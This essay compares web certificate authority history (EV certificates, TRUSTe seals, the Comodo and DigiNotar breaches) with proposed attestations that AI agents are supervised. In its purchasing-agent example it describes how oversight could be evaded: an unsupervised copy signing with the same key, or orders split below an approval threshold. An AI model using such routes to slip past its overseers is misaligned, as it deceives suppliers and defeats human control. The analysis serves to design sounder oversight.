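# What the failures of web certificate authorities teach about attesting that AI agents are supervised

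## What a certificate proves and what an attestation of supervision would have to prove

A digital certificate is a signed statement by one party about another, tied to a cryptographic key that the second party holds. Websites have used certificates, issued by certificate authorities (CAs), since the mid-1990s. The web's public key infrastructure, or web PKI, consists of these authorities and the browsers, rules and software that make certificates work.

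Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed something similar for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks, such as buying goods, without step-by-step direction. Under several of these proposals, an agent could show a stranger an attestation of supervision, which is a signed statement that a person or system outside the agent oversees it. The overseer is the person, organisation or automated system that supposedly watches the agent, approves its actions or can stop it. The web PKI is the obvious place to look for what could go wrong with these attestations, because it has run for about thirty years and its failures have left a long public record.

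### Keys, signatures and chains

Every certificate depends on a key pair, two values that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and hands out the public key. The owner's software uses the private key to sign documents, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. In RSA, one of the older schemes, the public key consists of a large number n and an exponent e, and the private key is a second exponent d. To sign a document, the software reduces it to a fixed-length number h, called its hash, and computes s = h^d mod n. To check the signature, the recipient computes s^e mod n and compares the result with the document's hash. (Real systems pad h first.) Changing even one character of the document after signing changes the hash, so the check fails.

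A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this document. It does not show that the document is true or who holds the key. When a browser connects to example.com, it receives a public key from whatever machine answers, and an attacker on the network could answer with his own key. To guard against this, a certificate lists the domain name, the public key, and start and end dates, and carries the signature of an authority that vouches that the key belongs to the domain.

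The browser now needs the authority's public key, which it reaches through a chain of certificates. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues certificates free of charge, keeps its main private key in an offline device and signs website certificates with an intermediate key, as Aas, Barnes and colleagues explain in *Let's Encrypt*. The server at example.com sends two certificates: its own, signed with the intermediate key, and one for the intermediate key, signed with the main key. The browser checks the name and dates on the first. It verifies the first certificate's signature with the public key in the second, and the second's signature with the public key in the authority's root certificate, which came with the browser or operating system. The chain ends there, because the root certificate is signed only with its own key. Finally, the server signs some fresh data from the connection,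 which proves that it holds its private key now and has not merely copied somebody else's certificate.

So the chain ends in a decision by a software company. Each large browser or operating system maker runs a root program, which is a list of accepted authorities with rules, including audits, for joining and staying on it. Getting onto these lists is slow. The organisation behind Let's Encrypt first looked into buying an existing root, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. In October 2014 it arranged for IdenTrust, which Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft already accepted, to vouch for it with a signature. All the major root programs had accepted Let's Encrypt's own root by August 2018, nearly three years after it opened to the public.

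### What a website certificate states

An ordinary website certificate is domain-validated, which means the authority states only that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain. Aas (2015), writing in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware* as head of the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, stressed that the certificate conveys nothing about who runs the site, what is on it or whether it is safe. A fraudster who registers a domain is entitled to a certificate for it.

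A claim this thin suits a machine check. In the most common version the steps are roughly these:

1. Software on the website's server asks the authority for a certificate for example.com.
2. The authority generates a random token and sends it to the software.
3. The software places a file with the token at an agreed address on example.com and reports back.
4. The authority fetches the file. It does so from several points on the network, because an attacker might be able to divert traffic near one of them.
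5. The software sends the public key it wants certified, in a request signed with the matching private key. The authority checks the signature and issues the certificate.

All this can take seconds, and no person takes part on either side. Let's Encrypt completed 266 million such challenges in 90 days of 2019, 86% of them by the file method, according to Aas and colleagues. By late 2025 it was often issuing ten million certificates a day (more than a hundred every second), according to its parent organisation, the Internet Security Research Group (2025).

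Even this check has gone wrong. An earlier variant required the applicant to install a test certificate on the server, and relied on hosting companies to stop customers from uploading certificates for domains they did not own. Early in 2018 the security researcher Franz Rosén showed that many companies did not do this, so one customer of a shared server could pass the check for another customer's domain. Let's Encrypt disabled the method at once and later phased it out.

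The authority's formal promise is narrower still. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of authorities and browser makers, writes the common rules for issuing website certificates. Under its *Latest Baseline Requirements*, an authority warrants that when it issued the certificate, it had a procedure for verifying the applicant's right to the domain or control of it, followed that procedure, and described it accurately. It does not warrant that the applicant will still control the domain next month. Since March 2026, a certificate may last up to 200 days, and the authority may issue it based on a domain check up to 200 days old. A certificate near its end date can therefore depend on a check made almost 400 days earlier. In March 2029, the limits fall to 47 days for the certificate and 10 days for the check.

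People read much more into certificates than this. *It builds trust with the customers*, a study by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark at Google, surveyed 1,880 Chrome users about the padlock that browsers showed beside the address of a site with an encrypted, certified connection. Only 11% took it to mean a secure connection and nothing else. From a list of answers, 74% ticked that the website is secure and 51% that it is safe to enter data there. Respondents also judged a mock web shop that displayed the padlock. Of those who mentioned the padlock, 89% said they would probably continue with their order, compared with 63% of the others. The survey used static pictures, which probably draw more attention to an icon than ordinary browsing does, as von Zezschwitz and colleagues concede. Google nevertheless decided to replace the padlock with a neutral symbol and cited the 11% figure, according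 to iTnews' *Chrome to drop lock icon showing HTTPS status*.

### The purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to buy parts. The agent places an order with a supplier it has never dealt with. With the order, it sends a signed statement that overseer O watches its actions and can stop it, and that a person approves every order above a set sum. The supplier is the relying party (whoever acts on a certificate) and has to decide whether to ship the goods.

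The statement has five parts, and each has a counterpart in a website certificate.

| Part | Website certificate | The agent's attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A domain name, unique worldwide | One running agent among possibly many copies |
| Claim | The key's holder controls the domain | O watches; O can stop the agent; a person approves large orders |
| Period | At most 200 days from issue | All the time that the agent is acting |
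| Issuer | An authority that the browser accepts | Open: the buyer, O, the agent's host or an outside auditor |
| Evidence | A random token that appears at the domain | Logs, drills, contracts, records of approval |

The first difference is in the subject, the thing a certificate identifies. Registries ensure that a domain name refers to only one thing, but nobody does the same for "the buyer's purchasing agent". *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "agent instance" for a model as set up for one user, with its own tools, memory and history of interactions, and compares it to a running process on a computer. Two instances of the same model may behave differently, and one may have an overseer while the other has none. The buyer could start a second copy without O and give it the same key, and every signature from that copy would pass the supplier's check.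 The supervised agent might also pass part of the job to sub-agents that O never sees. The paper lists as an open research question how anyone can verify that a certificate belongs to the instance they are dealing with.

The claim covers several things, some much easier to confirm than others. Approval is the easiest because it is a single event. A named person can sign a record of a particular order, and the supplier can check the signature before shipping. The signature would not show that the person read the order, and a buyer's agent could avoid the approval requirement by splitting one large purchase into four that each stay under the threshold.

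Watching is vaguer, because the word covers both reading every message before it goes out and looking through one in a hundred the next morning. O also need not be human. Chan and colleagues describe an oversight layer as a monitoring system that detects when someone should intervene, plus an interface for intervening, and they allow a trusted automated system to intervene. "O watches" could then mean that one program reads the output of another. This may work well, but a supplier who pictures a person at a screen has misunderstood it, much as most of Google's respondents misunderstood the padlock.

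An attestation that O can stop the agent concerns something O normally does not do. O may have had a stop button for a year and discover on first use that it halts the main program but still lets queued orders go out. Only a trial would show whether the button works, and the result would apply only to the agent as it was that day.

Chan and colleagues argue that a certificate should, at minimum, contain only claims about what people can feasibly know about an agent. They also warn that regular human oversight does not necessarily make an agent more trustworthy. Even a perfectly accurate attestation would therefore leave the supplier to judge whether O's supervision is any good.

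### Supervision can lapse while the certificate stays valid

The period is probably the hardest part. Control of a domain tends to persist, and until the domain changes hands, its owner only has to renew the registration to keep the certificate true. Supervision is an activity that somebody has to keep doing. If O's monitoring software crashes, the buyer stops paying O, or an engineer switches off the approval step to clear a backlog, the statement is false from that moment, even though the signature still verifies and the end date may be months away.

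In 2015, when many people wanted authorities to refuse certificates to fraudulent websites, Aas argued that authorities can't continuously monitor a site's content, which can change much faster than certificates are issued or withdrawn. Let's Encrypt nevertheless checked Google's list of dangerous sites before issuing certificates until January 2019. The central claim of the purchasing agent's attestation has the same weakness. A domain certificate avoids it because it doesn't cover content.

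A website certificate also gets a partial live test at every connection, when the server signs fresh data to prove that it holds the key. The purchasing agent can pass the same test with O switched off, because the test checks only the key. A shorter validity period would limit the damage, since an attestation that expires after an hour can mislead for an hour at most. But the issuer would then have to check every hour that O is working, rather than re-sign an old finding.

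Any certificate authority can test control of example.com from outside, because web servers answer everybody. Supervision is harder to check because it happens inside the buyer's company or O's. Chan and colleagues name users, the companies that deploy agents and third-party auditors as possible sources of claims. The buyer and O know the most, but both have an interest in reporting that all is well, because the buyer wants its order accepted and O may be selling its oversight as a service. An outside auditor has less of a stake in the individual order but depends on what the buyer lets it see. The supplier also needs a reason to accept the issuer's key, and suppliers have no shared equivalent of a browser's root list.

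The token test works because placing the file is nearly the same as controlling the website, and a stranger has almost no chance of guessing the token. (Where the CA/Browser Forum's rules call for a random value, they require at least 112 bits of entropy, so a single guess has about a 1 in 5 × 10^33 chance of succeeding.) Supervision has no equally direct test. An issuer could stage a drill, for example by inserting an absurd order above the limit to see whether a person refuses it, or by asking O to halt the agent and timing the result. A drill provides real evidence, but an overseer who expects one may be more alert than usual. Logs would cover ordinary days as well, but Chan and colleagues note that certifying properties from interaction logs raises privacy concerns. A purchasing agent's logs, for instance, may well contain the highest price the buyer is willing to pay.

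### No agreed standard

As of December 2026, no agreed standard for attestations of supervision exists. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, observes that some agents already interact with unknown counterparties on the open internet, where no central authority governs them. It lists standards for agent identity among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies have yet to fill. A supplier has to know which agent it is dealing with before it can rely on an attestation that O supervises that agent.

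The proposals of 2024 to 2026 also certify different things: who is responsible for an agent, what its owner has authorised it to do, which program a machine is running, or whether a named person approved one particular action. Each overlaps with what the purchasing agent's supplier wants to know, and a supplier could easily mistake one for another.

Three questions therefore apply to every such scheme, whether for websites or for agents. The first is who issues the statement and what the issuer stands to gain or lose by it. The second is what exactly the statement certifies, about which subject and for how long. The third is how the scheme fails, meaning how false statements come into use or true ones go out of date, who can notice, and what a relying party can do in the meantime.

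## 1995 to 2010: audited authorities and certificates that promised more

When Netscape added encrypted connections to its browser in the mid-1990s, it had to decide whose signatures the browser would accept. It shipped the browser with the keys of a handful of companies, chosen largely through business dealings with Netscape. As more companies applied, browser makers wanted somebody else to check them, and during the 2000s they came to require a report from an independent auditor. The auditor used either WebTrust, a scheme from the American and Canadian accountants' institutes, or criteria from ETSI, a European standards body.

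Under both schemes, the authority writes a practice statement that sets out how it checks applicants, guards its keys and withdraws certificates. Auditors compare the authority's work with this statement and with the scheme's criteria. They read procedures and logs, look at who can enter the room with the signing machines, and check whether the paperwork behind a sample of certificates is complete. Their report covers a past period, usually a year.

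Auditors re-check only a sample of an authority's certificates, and they don't normally try to break into its network. The authority also chooses and pays its auditors. DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, had passed its audits before intruders took over its systems in 2011.

Any authority on the browsers' list could sign a certificate for any domain, and browsers gave every authority's signature equal weight. Suppose 100 authorities each run a 1% risk per year that someone tricks them or breaks in. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one authority fails in a given year is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A bank that buys its certificate from the most careful authority is still exposed to failures at the other 99. The bank would also have had trouble noticing a false certificate, because even in the early 2010s nobody had a complete public list of website certificates or of the organisations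 able to sign them.

### Who pays and who bears the loss

A website's owner pays for its certificate, but visitors rely on it. The owner mainly needs browsers to accept it, and browsers accept a careless authority's work as readily as a careful one's, so it makes sense to buy a cheap certificate that arrives quickly. If an authority wrongly certifies a fraudster's key for a bank's domain, the bank and its customers bear the losses, though they had no part in the sale.

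In *Security Economics in the HTTPS Value Chain*, Asghari, van Eeten and colleagues studied the certificate market using the SSL Observatory, a large collection of certificates from public web servers. They found that a few sellers dominated the market. To their surprise, they found no race to the bottom, in which authorities undercut each other on price and save on checks, although one would expect it with incentives like these.

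Schneier (2014), in *Economic Failures of HTTPS Encryption*, quotes the conclusion of a related paper, which lists four other faults in the same market: one compromised authority endangers everybody, browser makers cannot drop the largest authorities, authorities hide security incidents, and users bear the damage. The quoted paper also reports very large price differences.

I would expect those price differences to have little to do with the quality of checking, which buyers can hardly observe.

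Certificates of the same type do the same job in a browser, so buyers who pay more may be paying for customer support or a familiar name. They may also be paying to reduce the risk that browsers will suddenly stop accepting their certificates. A browser maker that drops a huge authority breaks a good part of the web for its own users, so that authority's customers need not worry much about this happening. That gives buyers a reason to choose an authority for its size, whatever its security record.

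### Extended Validation

Authorities could charge more if they certified more. In 2007 they and the browser makers introduced the Extended Validation (EV) certificate, which names the company behind a website. Internet Explorer 7 began supporting it that February using draft rules, according to Microsoft's *Extended Validation Guidelines v1 Released!*, and the final rules followed in June. Browsers displayed the company's name next to the address, often in green. The CA/Browser Forum announced that organisations had deployed about 5,000 of these certificates by April 2008.

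The checks were much more extensive than looking for a token on a web server. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2007) required an authority to confirm with the government registry that the company existed under the stated name. The authority also had to verify the company's address, telephone number, business operations and right to the domain, and to establish that the people who requested the certificate and signed the contract had the company's permission. Before issuing the certificate, it had to check the whole file for inconsistencies. It also needed a second WebTrust audit specific to EV, or an equivalent, and professional liability insurance of at least $5 million. A certificate could last 27 months and rely on company data up to a year old, so the last registry check could be 39 months old by the time it expired.

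One stated purpose of the rules was to help combat phishing, in which a fraudster imitates a known site to collect passwords or card numbers. The rules also explicitly gave no assurance that the company was "trustworthy, honest, or reputable in its business dealings", or that it was safe to do business with. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Extended Validation Guidelines* (2026) keep both the purpose and the disclaimer. A note in them encourages authorities to follow each revision on its specified date without waiting for the audit criteria to be updated, so an auditor may be using older rules than the authority.

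Ian Carroll, a security researcher, showed how little the company name proved. The payment processor Stripe, Inc is a Delaware company. Carroll legally registered another Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and bought an EV certificate for it from Comodo, a large authority. *Extended Validation Is Broken* (Bramus, 2018) quotes him as saying that he spent $100 on the company, $77 on the certificate and less than an hour of his time. The certificate arrived about 48 hours after he set up the company. It contained the state of incorporation and the registration number, which would have told the two companies apart, but browsers showed neither beside the address.

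James Burton registered a British company called "Identity Verified" and obtained an EV certificate for it (Burton, 2018, *Final part of phishing with EV*). A visitor could easily have mistaken the company's name for the browser's own assessment of the site.

Carroll also tested the business directories that authorities relied on for their checks. The rules let authorities take some facts from a "qualified independent information source", or QIIS, which in the United States was often the business directory Dun & Bradstreet. In *Concerns with Dun & Bradstreet as a QIIS*, Carroll (2018) reports that the directory accepted a non-existent address in Ohio for his company named Stripe. For a second company, named Cloudflare, Inc, it accepted an address one street number away from the well-known internet company's. He then passed Comodo's telephone check for the second company because the directory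 listed his own number. Comodo dropped both orders before issuing a certificate, so some person or process there did catch the problem.

Certificate authorities didn't know what to do about the Kentucky company. Comodo revoked its certificate in March 2018, at least four months after issuing it. GoDaddy issued a new one in April and revoked it within hours. Hardeman (2018) started an argument about the case on Mozilla's public mailing list with *Sigh. stripe.ian.sh back with EV certificate for Stripe, Inc of Kentucky*. Wayne Thayer of Mozilla pointed to a rule that authorities must revoke certificates containing misleading information. Eric Mill, another participant, answered that the information correctly described Carroll's company and asked why the payment processor deserved the name more than Carroll did. Hardeman thought that an accurate statement could still mislead, because most people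 who know the name Stripe think of the payment company.

Comodo CA (2018) eventually apologised and said it had revoked the certificate in error, since Carroll had made no known attempt to deceive anyone with it. DigiCert (2018), a competitor, acknowledged that the rules allowed researchers to obtain EV certificates for both famous names. Everyone had followed the procedure for verifying a company's name, but the procedure did not adequately handle two companies with the same name.

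### Whether anybody looked

The lookalike companies mattered only if people used the name to decide what to do. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019) tested this at Google in *The Web's Identity Crisis*. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the EV company name from a random 1% of users of its standard release and kept showing it to another random 1%, with millions of installations in each group. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have left sites sooner, submitted fewer forms or held back their card details.

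| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Form submissions per page visit | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Saved-card suggestions that users accepted | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Visits that ended with a closed tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Downloads per page visit | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Visits in which users opened the site-information box | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. For forms, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.30 percentage points fewer submissions to 0.37 more, so any average effect was probably small. Users who saw the name opened the information box more than ten times as often, but rarely did anything in it. They may have been curious or pressed a large button by accident.

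One of the 20 most-visited EV sites was an exception. Users who weren't shown the name visited it an average of 14.31 times, compared with 18.57 for those who were, and the difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The counts weren't adjusted for how much each group browsed overall, so the difference could reflect ordinary variation.

A bigger limitation, which Thompson and colleagues acknowledge, is that the sites were genuine and nothing else about them looked wrong. A missing company name might prompt somebody to look twice at a fake PayPal page with an odd address, but the experiment could not test that.

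A survey by Thompson and colleagues tested something closer to Carroll's attack. It showed 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one, with a company name and a country code beside the address. Some participants saw the right country, and others saw Mexico, Russia, Brazil or no country. The code made no significant difference to how comfortable they felt logging in, and no more than 8% of any group remarked on it. A different country beside the name would probably not have helped many people spot a lookalike.

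Browser makers gave up on the indicator. Safari had already dropped the company name in 2018, and Chrome and Firefox were to move it into a panel that users have to open, on 10 September and 22 October 2019 respectively, according to Computerworld's *Chrome, Firefox to expunge Extended Validation cert signals*. In an explanation published by Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser, the Chrome team conceded that no single study proved the indicator useless but found the research as a whole persuasive. At Mozilla, Hofmann (2019) added in *Intent to Ship* that nobody had come up with a fix in the 18 months since the demonstration with colliding names. Authorities can still issue EV certificates, and the Forum last revised the rules in July 2026.

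### Phishing sites with valid certificates

The operator of an ordinary phishing site can get a valid certificate by controlling the site's domain, without setting up a lookalike company. By 2019 fraudulent sites commonly used these certificates, which don't name a company. That June the FBI warned the public not to trust a website just because it had a lock icon or "https" in the address bar.

The address should still reveal the fraud, but many people don't know which part of it to read. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com and asked them to identify the website. The owner of tinyurl.com controls that address, but 85% answered Google and only 13% gave the site's real identity. Six alternative designs meant to draw attention to the last part of the address did not significantly change how comfortable people felt about logging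 in. The participants were looking at a screenshot and had no password at stake, but people seem unlikely to read addresses more carefully when nobody is asking them questions.

A customer who correctly identifies the company behind a website can still lose money. Burton quotes a scenario from Gerv Markham, who worked on Mozilla's certificate policy, in which a shop obtains an EV certificate shortly before Christmas, takes orders for a week and disappears. Every check of the shop's identity could be correct, but to warn customers, someone would have to certify how it behaves.

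### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted a seal

TRUSTe, founded in the 1990s, did certify behaviour. A website that met its privacy requirements could display its seal for a fee of up to $7,999 a year. The seals were images on a web page rather than signed certificates, but as with certificate authorities, the website's owner paid the certifier. Edelman (2006) pointed out that such a certifier earns a fee for each approval and nothing for a rejection.

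Benjamin Edelman, an economist, wanted to know whether the seal told visitors anything. Let s mean that a site has the seal and t that it is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, seeing the seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if

P(s | t) > P(s | not t),

that is, if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Adverse selection, in which the worst candidates are the keenest to apply, could reverse the inequality.

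To test this, Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, measured trustworthiness independently of the certifiers, using ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor. Its software visited websites, gave each registration form its own email address and counted the junk mail that came back. It also installed the sites' programs in isolated virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the ratings with TRUSTe's membership list and about half a million of the most popular websites.

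SiteAdvisor rated 50 of the 924 sites with the seal untrustworthy, or 5.4%, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Expressed as in the inequality, 0.38% of untrustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones. One member, Maxmoolah, offered "free" gifts, and a single email address that Edelman gave it in a test received 485 emails a week.

The seal was still associated with lower trustworthiness when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads. He ran this check because sites that buy seals tend to be complicated, and a site with many forms and downloads has more ways to fail an automated test. He also found that the untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members had risen from none of 28 sites in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. This trend is weaker evidence, because he had only current ratings and had to assume that sites had always behaved the same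 way.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed on average and that every successful one had to change something first. It could also have objected to the study's criteria, since SiteAdvisor measured adware and the volume of email, which TRUSTe's rules did not restrict. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, justified these criteria by saying that users took the seal as a general sign of good practice, so he measured what they cared about. That is a fair test of how useful the seal was to users, but it doesn't show that TRUSTe misapplied its own rules.

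TRUSTe's enforcement record is harder to defend. TRUSTe relied heavily on sites' descriptions of themselves. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Edelman cites a report that it revoked only two certifications in ten years. Its terms forbade users to rely on its certifications.

BBBOnLine, a rival seal, examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, about 1%. Three sites are too few to support a firm conclusion, and none of Edelman's regressions found a statistically significant effect for this seal. The closer checks were also slow. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, reported only 631 certificates in total, and later stopped accepting new applicants.

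### What the supplier would learn from a badge

An attestation that a named overseer supervises a purchasing agent resembles the TRUSTe seal more than a domain certificate, because it describes conduct. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 purchasing agents are properly supervised and 100 are not, and that an issuer sells attestations based on a questionnaire. Of the properly supervised agents, 40% get one, compared with 60% of the others, because suppliers have started to question their supervision. The attestation then covers 360 properly supervised agents and 60 that are not. An agent with an attestation therefore has a 14% chance of lacking proper supervision, compared with 10% for an agent picked at random. Drills that exposed 50 of those 60 would cut the figure to under 3%, but someone would have to pay for them.

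These numbers are invented, and supervised buyers might be the keener customers. The TRUSTe study is a reason to measure this before relying on the badge.

A true attestation could also mislead. "A person approves every order above $10,000" may be true even if an employee clicks through 200 orders in a morning. The supplier may take it to mean that someone has considered whether the buyer needs the parts and can pay for them, just as people took the browser's padlock to mean that a shop was honest.

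Most browser users never noticed that a company name was missing, but a supplier's software can check every order and refuse any large one that lacks an attestation from an issuer on its list. It can also compare registration numbers, so it would not confuse a Kentucky company with a Delaware one. But an employee has to write the rule, and if that employee misunderstands what "O watches" covers, the software will apply the mistake to every order. A strict rule also makes the attestation more valuable to buyers whose orders would be refused without it.

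Unlike website visitors, suppliers keep records of what went wrong. A large supplier could use its records to repeat Edelman's comparison, checking whether agents with an attestation have a lower rate of disputed orders than agents without one. It would need many orders, since even Edelman's half a million websites included only 50 bad ones with the TRUSTe seal.

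## 2011: the break-ins at Comodo and DigiNotar

Ian Carroll's certificates for Stripe, Inc were accurate, even if they could mislead, whereas the certificates that intruders obtained from two authorities in 2011 falsely listed an intruder's key as belonging to Google, Yahoo or Skype. Browsers accepted both authorities' signatures.

### Comodo, March 2011

Comodo let partner companies check applicants on its behalf and order certificates through accounts on its system. On 15 March 2011 an intruder got into one partner's account, created a user name for himself and ordered nine certificates. Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) lists three for login.yahoo.com and one each for www.google.com, mail.google.com, login.skype.com, login.live.com (a Microsoft login page) and addons.mozilla.org, where Firefox users download extensions. The ninth named "global trustee", which isn't a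 domain. Comodo's own servers and signing keys were not compromised. Its system issued the certificates because the orders seemed to come from an authorised partner.

Comodo discovered the orders within hours and revoked all nine certificates. It could confirm only that the intruder had received one of them, the certificate for login.yahoo.com, which appeared on a website in Iran. Comodo had revoked that certificate by the time anyone tested it, and the website soon went offline. Comodo reported no cases of intercepted traffic.

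Comodo immediately alerted browser makers and the domain owners. Browser makers then blocked the nine certificates in their software, because an attacker who controls a victim's network may also be able to block the usual revocation check. The public learned of the break-in about a week later. On 22 March the researcher Jacob Appelbaum used a mailing list to announce a blog post about detecting such break-ins, and Hodges (2011), in *comodo incident report*, replied the next day with a link to Comodo's account.

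Comodo concluded that a state was probably behind the attack. It cited an internet address in Tehran, the choice of targets that carry private messages rather than money, and the attacker's need to control the domain name system (DNS), which translates names into network addresses. The choice of targets is more persuasive than the other two points. The address is weak evidence because intruders often work through other people's computers, and the DNS argument isn't decisive because someone who runs a local network can also redirect its users.

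### DigiNotar, June to September 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority with about 50 employees. It sold ordinary website certificates, as well as certificates for legally binding electronic signatures and for government services under a state scheme called PKIoverheid. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the security firm Fox-IT's final report to the Dutch government, reconstructed the break-in.

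| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | An intruder enters DigiNotar's public web servers |
| 1 July | He reaches the part of the network that holds the signing servers |
| 10 July | He issues his first false certificates, including one for Google |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them |
| 28 July | DigiNotar learns that someone in Iran has checked a false certificate |
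| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Google users in Iran begins |
| 28 August | An Iranian user posts a warning that his browser displayed |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |
| 3 September | The Dutch state publicly withdraws its trust in DigiNotar |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a special hardware device inside a physically secure room, but the intruder could use them without removing them or entering the room. According to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* (Prins, 2011), all eight signing servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator's weak password gave access to all of them. From those servers, the intruder could have the device sign whatever he wanted while a key was active. Employees activated keys with smartcards, but DigiNotar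 could produce almost no records of when they had done so.

Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates. They included 26 for \*.google.com (the asterisk covers every address that ends in google.com), 25 for www.cia.gov, 22 for \*.skype.com and 19 each for Yahoo's login page and twitter.com. Another 187 carried the names of rival authorities, such as "VeriSign Root CA", although Prins believed these could not sign further certificates.

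There may have been more false certificates than those identified. The intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were stored on servers he controlled. Suspicious entries could still indicate false certificates, but a log without such entries did not rule them out. For example, DigiNotar's records did not include the serial number of the false Google certificate that turned up in Iran.

Someone used that certificate to impersonate Google. The attacker most likely planted false entries in Iranian DNS servers, which sent people trying to reach Google to a different machine. Their browsers showed no warning because the certificate came from an accepted authority. The attacker could collect passwords and login cookies, which open a mailbox without a password. With access to someone's email, the attacker could also reset the passwords for that person's other accounts.

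The scale is known because many browsers check with the issuing authority that a certificate is still valid. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses that sent these requests for the Google certificate, and 95% of the requests came from Iran. Most of the others came from proxies and similar services that hide a user's location, so many of those users were probably in Iran too. The number of people is uncertain because several can share an address and some old browsers never ran the check.

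DigiNotar's server replied to these browsers 654,313 times that the certificate was good. The standard prescribed this answer for any serial number that the authority had not revoked, even one it had no record of. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its server to answer "revoked" unless the number was on a list of certificates known to be genuine.

### Forty-one days of silence

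DigiNotar had an automated daily test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, but the test had stopped working. When it resumed on 19 July, it showed that the two didn't match, and DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates that day. It revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July. About 200 of the 531 remained unrevoked, including the one the attacker used against Google's users.

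By the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion. It did not promptly inform its customers or the government, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, an analysis by ENISA, the EU's network security agency. The phone call from the government's response team came on 29 August, 41 days after the company discovered the intrusion on 19 July. DigiNotar formally reported the break-in to the police a week later. DShield's *DigiNotar audit*, a summary of the interim report, dates the first detection to 19 June, which would make the gap 71 days, but Fox-IT's final report gives the July date.

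The large-scale interception began 16 days after 19 July. If DigiNotar had warned browser makers at once, as Comodo did, they could have blocked its certificates before most of the victims saw one. Throughout August, DigiNotar's own server also received evidence of the interception, hundreds of thousands of queries about a serial number that DigiNotar had no record of. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend that authorities watch for such queries.

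The warning came from Chrome. Google had built into the browser a list of the keys it accepted for its own sites, and DigiNotar's wasn't on it, so Chrome refused the certificate even though every signature in the chain was valid. A customer of an Iranian internet provider posted the warning on a Google support forum. The German government's computer emergency team told its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar around midday on 29 August. DigiNotar revoked the certificate shortly before seven that evening.

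The discovery was partly luck. Chrome's list covered few sites besides Google's, so a false certificate for a small bank would probably have produced no warning. The user also had to think the warning was worth reporting.

### What the clean audit missed

PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) certified on 1 November 2010 that DigiNotar's management system met the European ETSI standards for issuing certificates, including Extended Validation certificates. The certification covered how DigiNotar generated and revoked certificates. It was to last three years, with yearly follow-up audits.

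Less than eight months later, the intruder was inside DigiNotar's systems. Prins found that the public web servers ran out-of-date software, the machines he investigated had no antivirus protection, and critical servers contained malicious programs that antivirus software would normally detect. DigiNotar also had no secure central log. F-Secure had reported traces of an apparent break-in to DigiNotar's website from May 2009, before the audit, but Prins had not yet examined these in detail.

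In an earlier PricewaterhouseCoopers audit report on DigiNotar, de Bruijn (2008) warned that the audit might miss errors or fraud and that later changes could invalidate its conclusions. Some of the weaknesses may have appeared after November 2010, but DigiNotar is less likely to have put all its signing servers under one password in those few months.

The Dutch regulator, OPTA, later found that DigiNotar had violated one of the same ETSI standards on quite a few points, as the SANS Internet Storm Center reported. OPTA had demanded PricewaterhouseCoopers' latest audit report on 31 August, but it established the violations from Fox-IT's findings, according to ACM's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar*, a decision on the withdrawal of DigiNotar's registration. Fox-IT had copied disks from 265 systems, which is more than any routine audit does, and few authorities would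 pay for an audit that thorough.

Even a technical inspection could miss most of a break-in. A security firm that regularly tested DigiNotar's defences examined the break-in during July and identified two compromised signing servers. Fox-IT later found that all eight had been compromised.

### Why the Dutch state hesitated

On 30 August DigiNotar told the government that the break-in affected only certificates under its own brand. Browser makers that were removing DigiNotar initially kept trusting its government certificates at the request of the Dutch authorities. On the afternoon of 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could not rule out false government certificates as well.

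The Dutch security and justice inspectorate's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis* describes the choice that followed. The tax administration, municipalities and many companies depended on DigiNotar's certificates, often to secure automated messages between computers. Rejecting the certificates could halt that traffic, but continuing to accept them would leave it open to forgery. Officials didn't have a complete list of who used the certificates, and the information reached them in fragments.

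That night the interior minister announced that he could not guarantee the reliability of government websites and withdrew the state's trust in DigiNotar. The state took over the company's operations with the consent of its American owner, Vasco. Officials wanted DigiNotar to keep maintaining records and revoking certificates while customers moved to other authorities. They also hoped to stop browser makers from rejecting every certificate in the state's scheme, including those from authorities that had not been breached.

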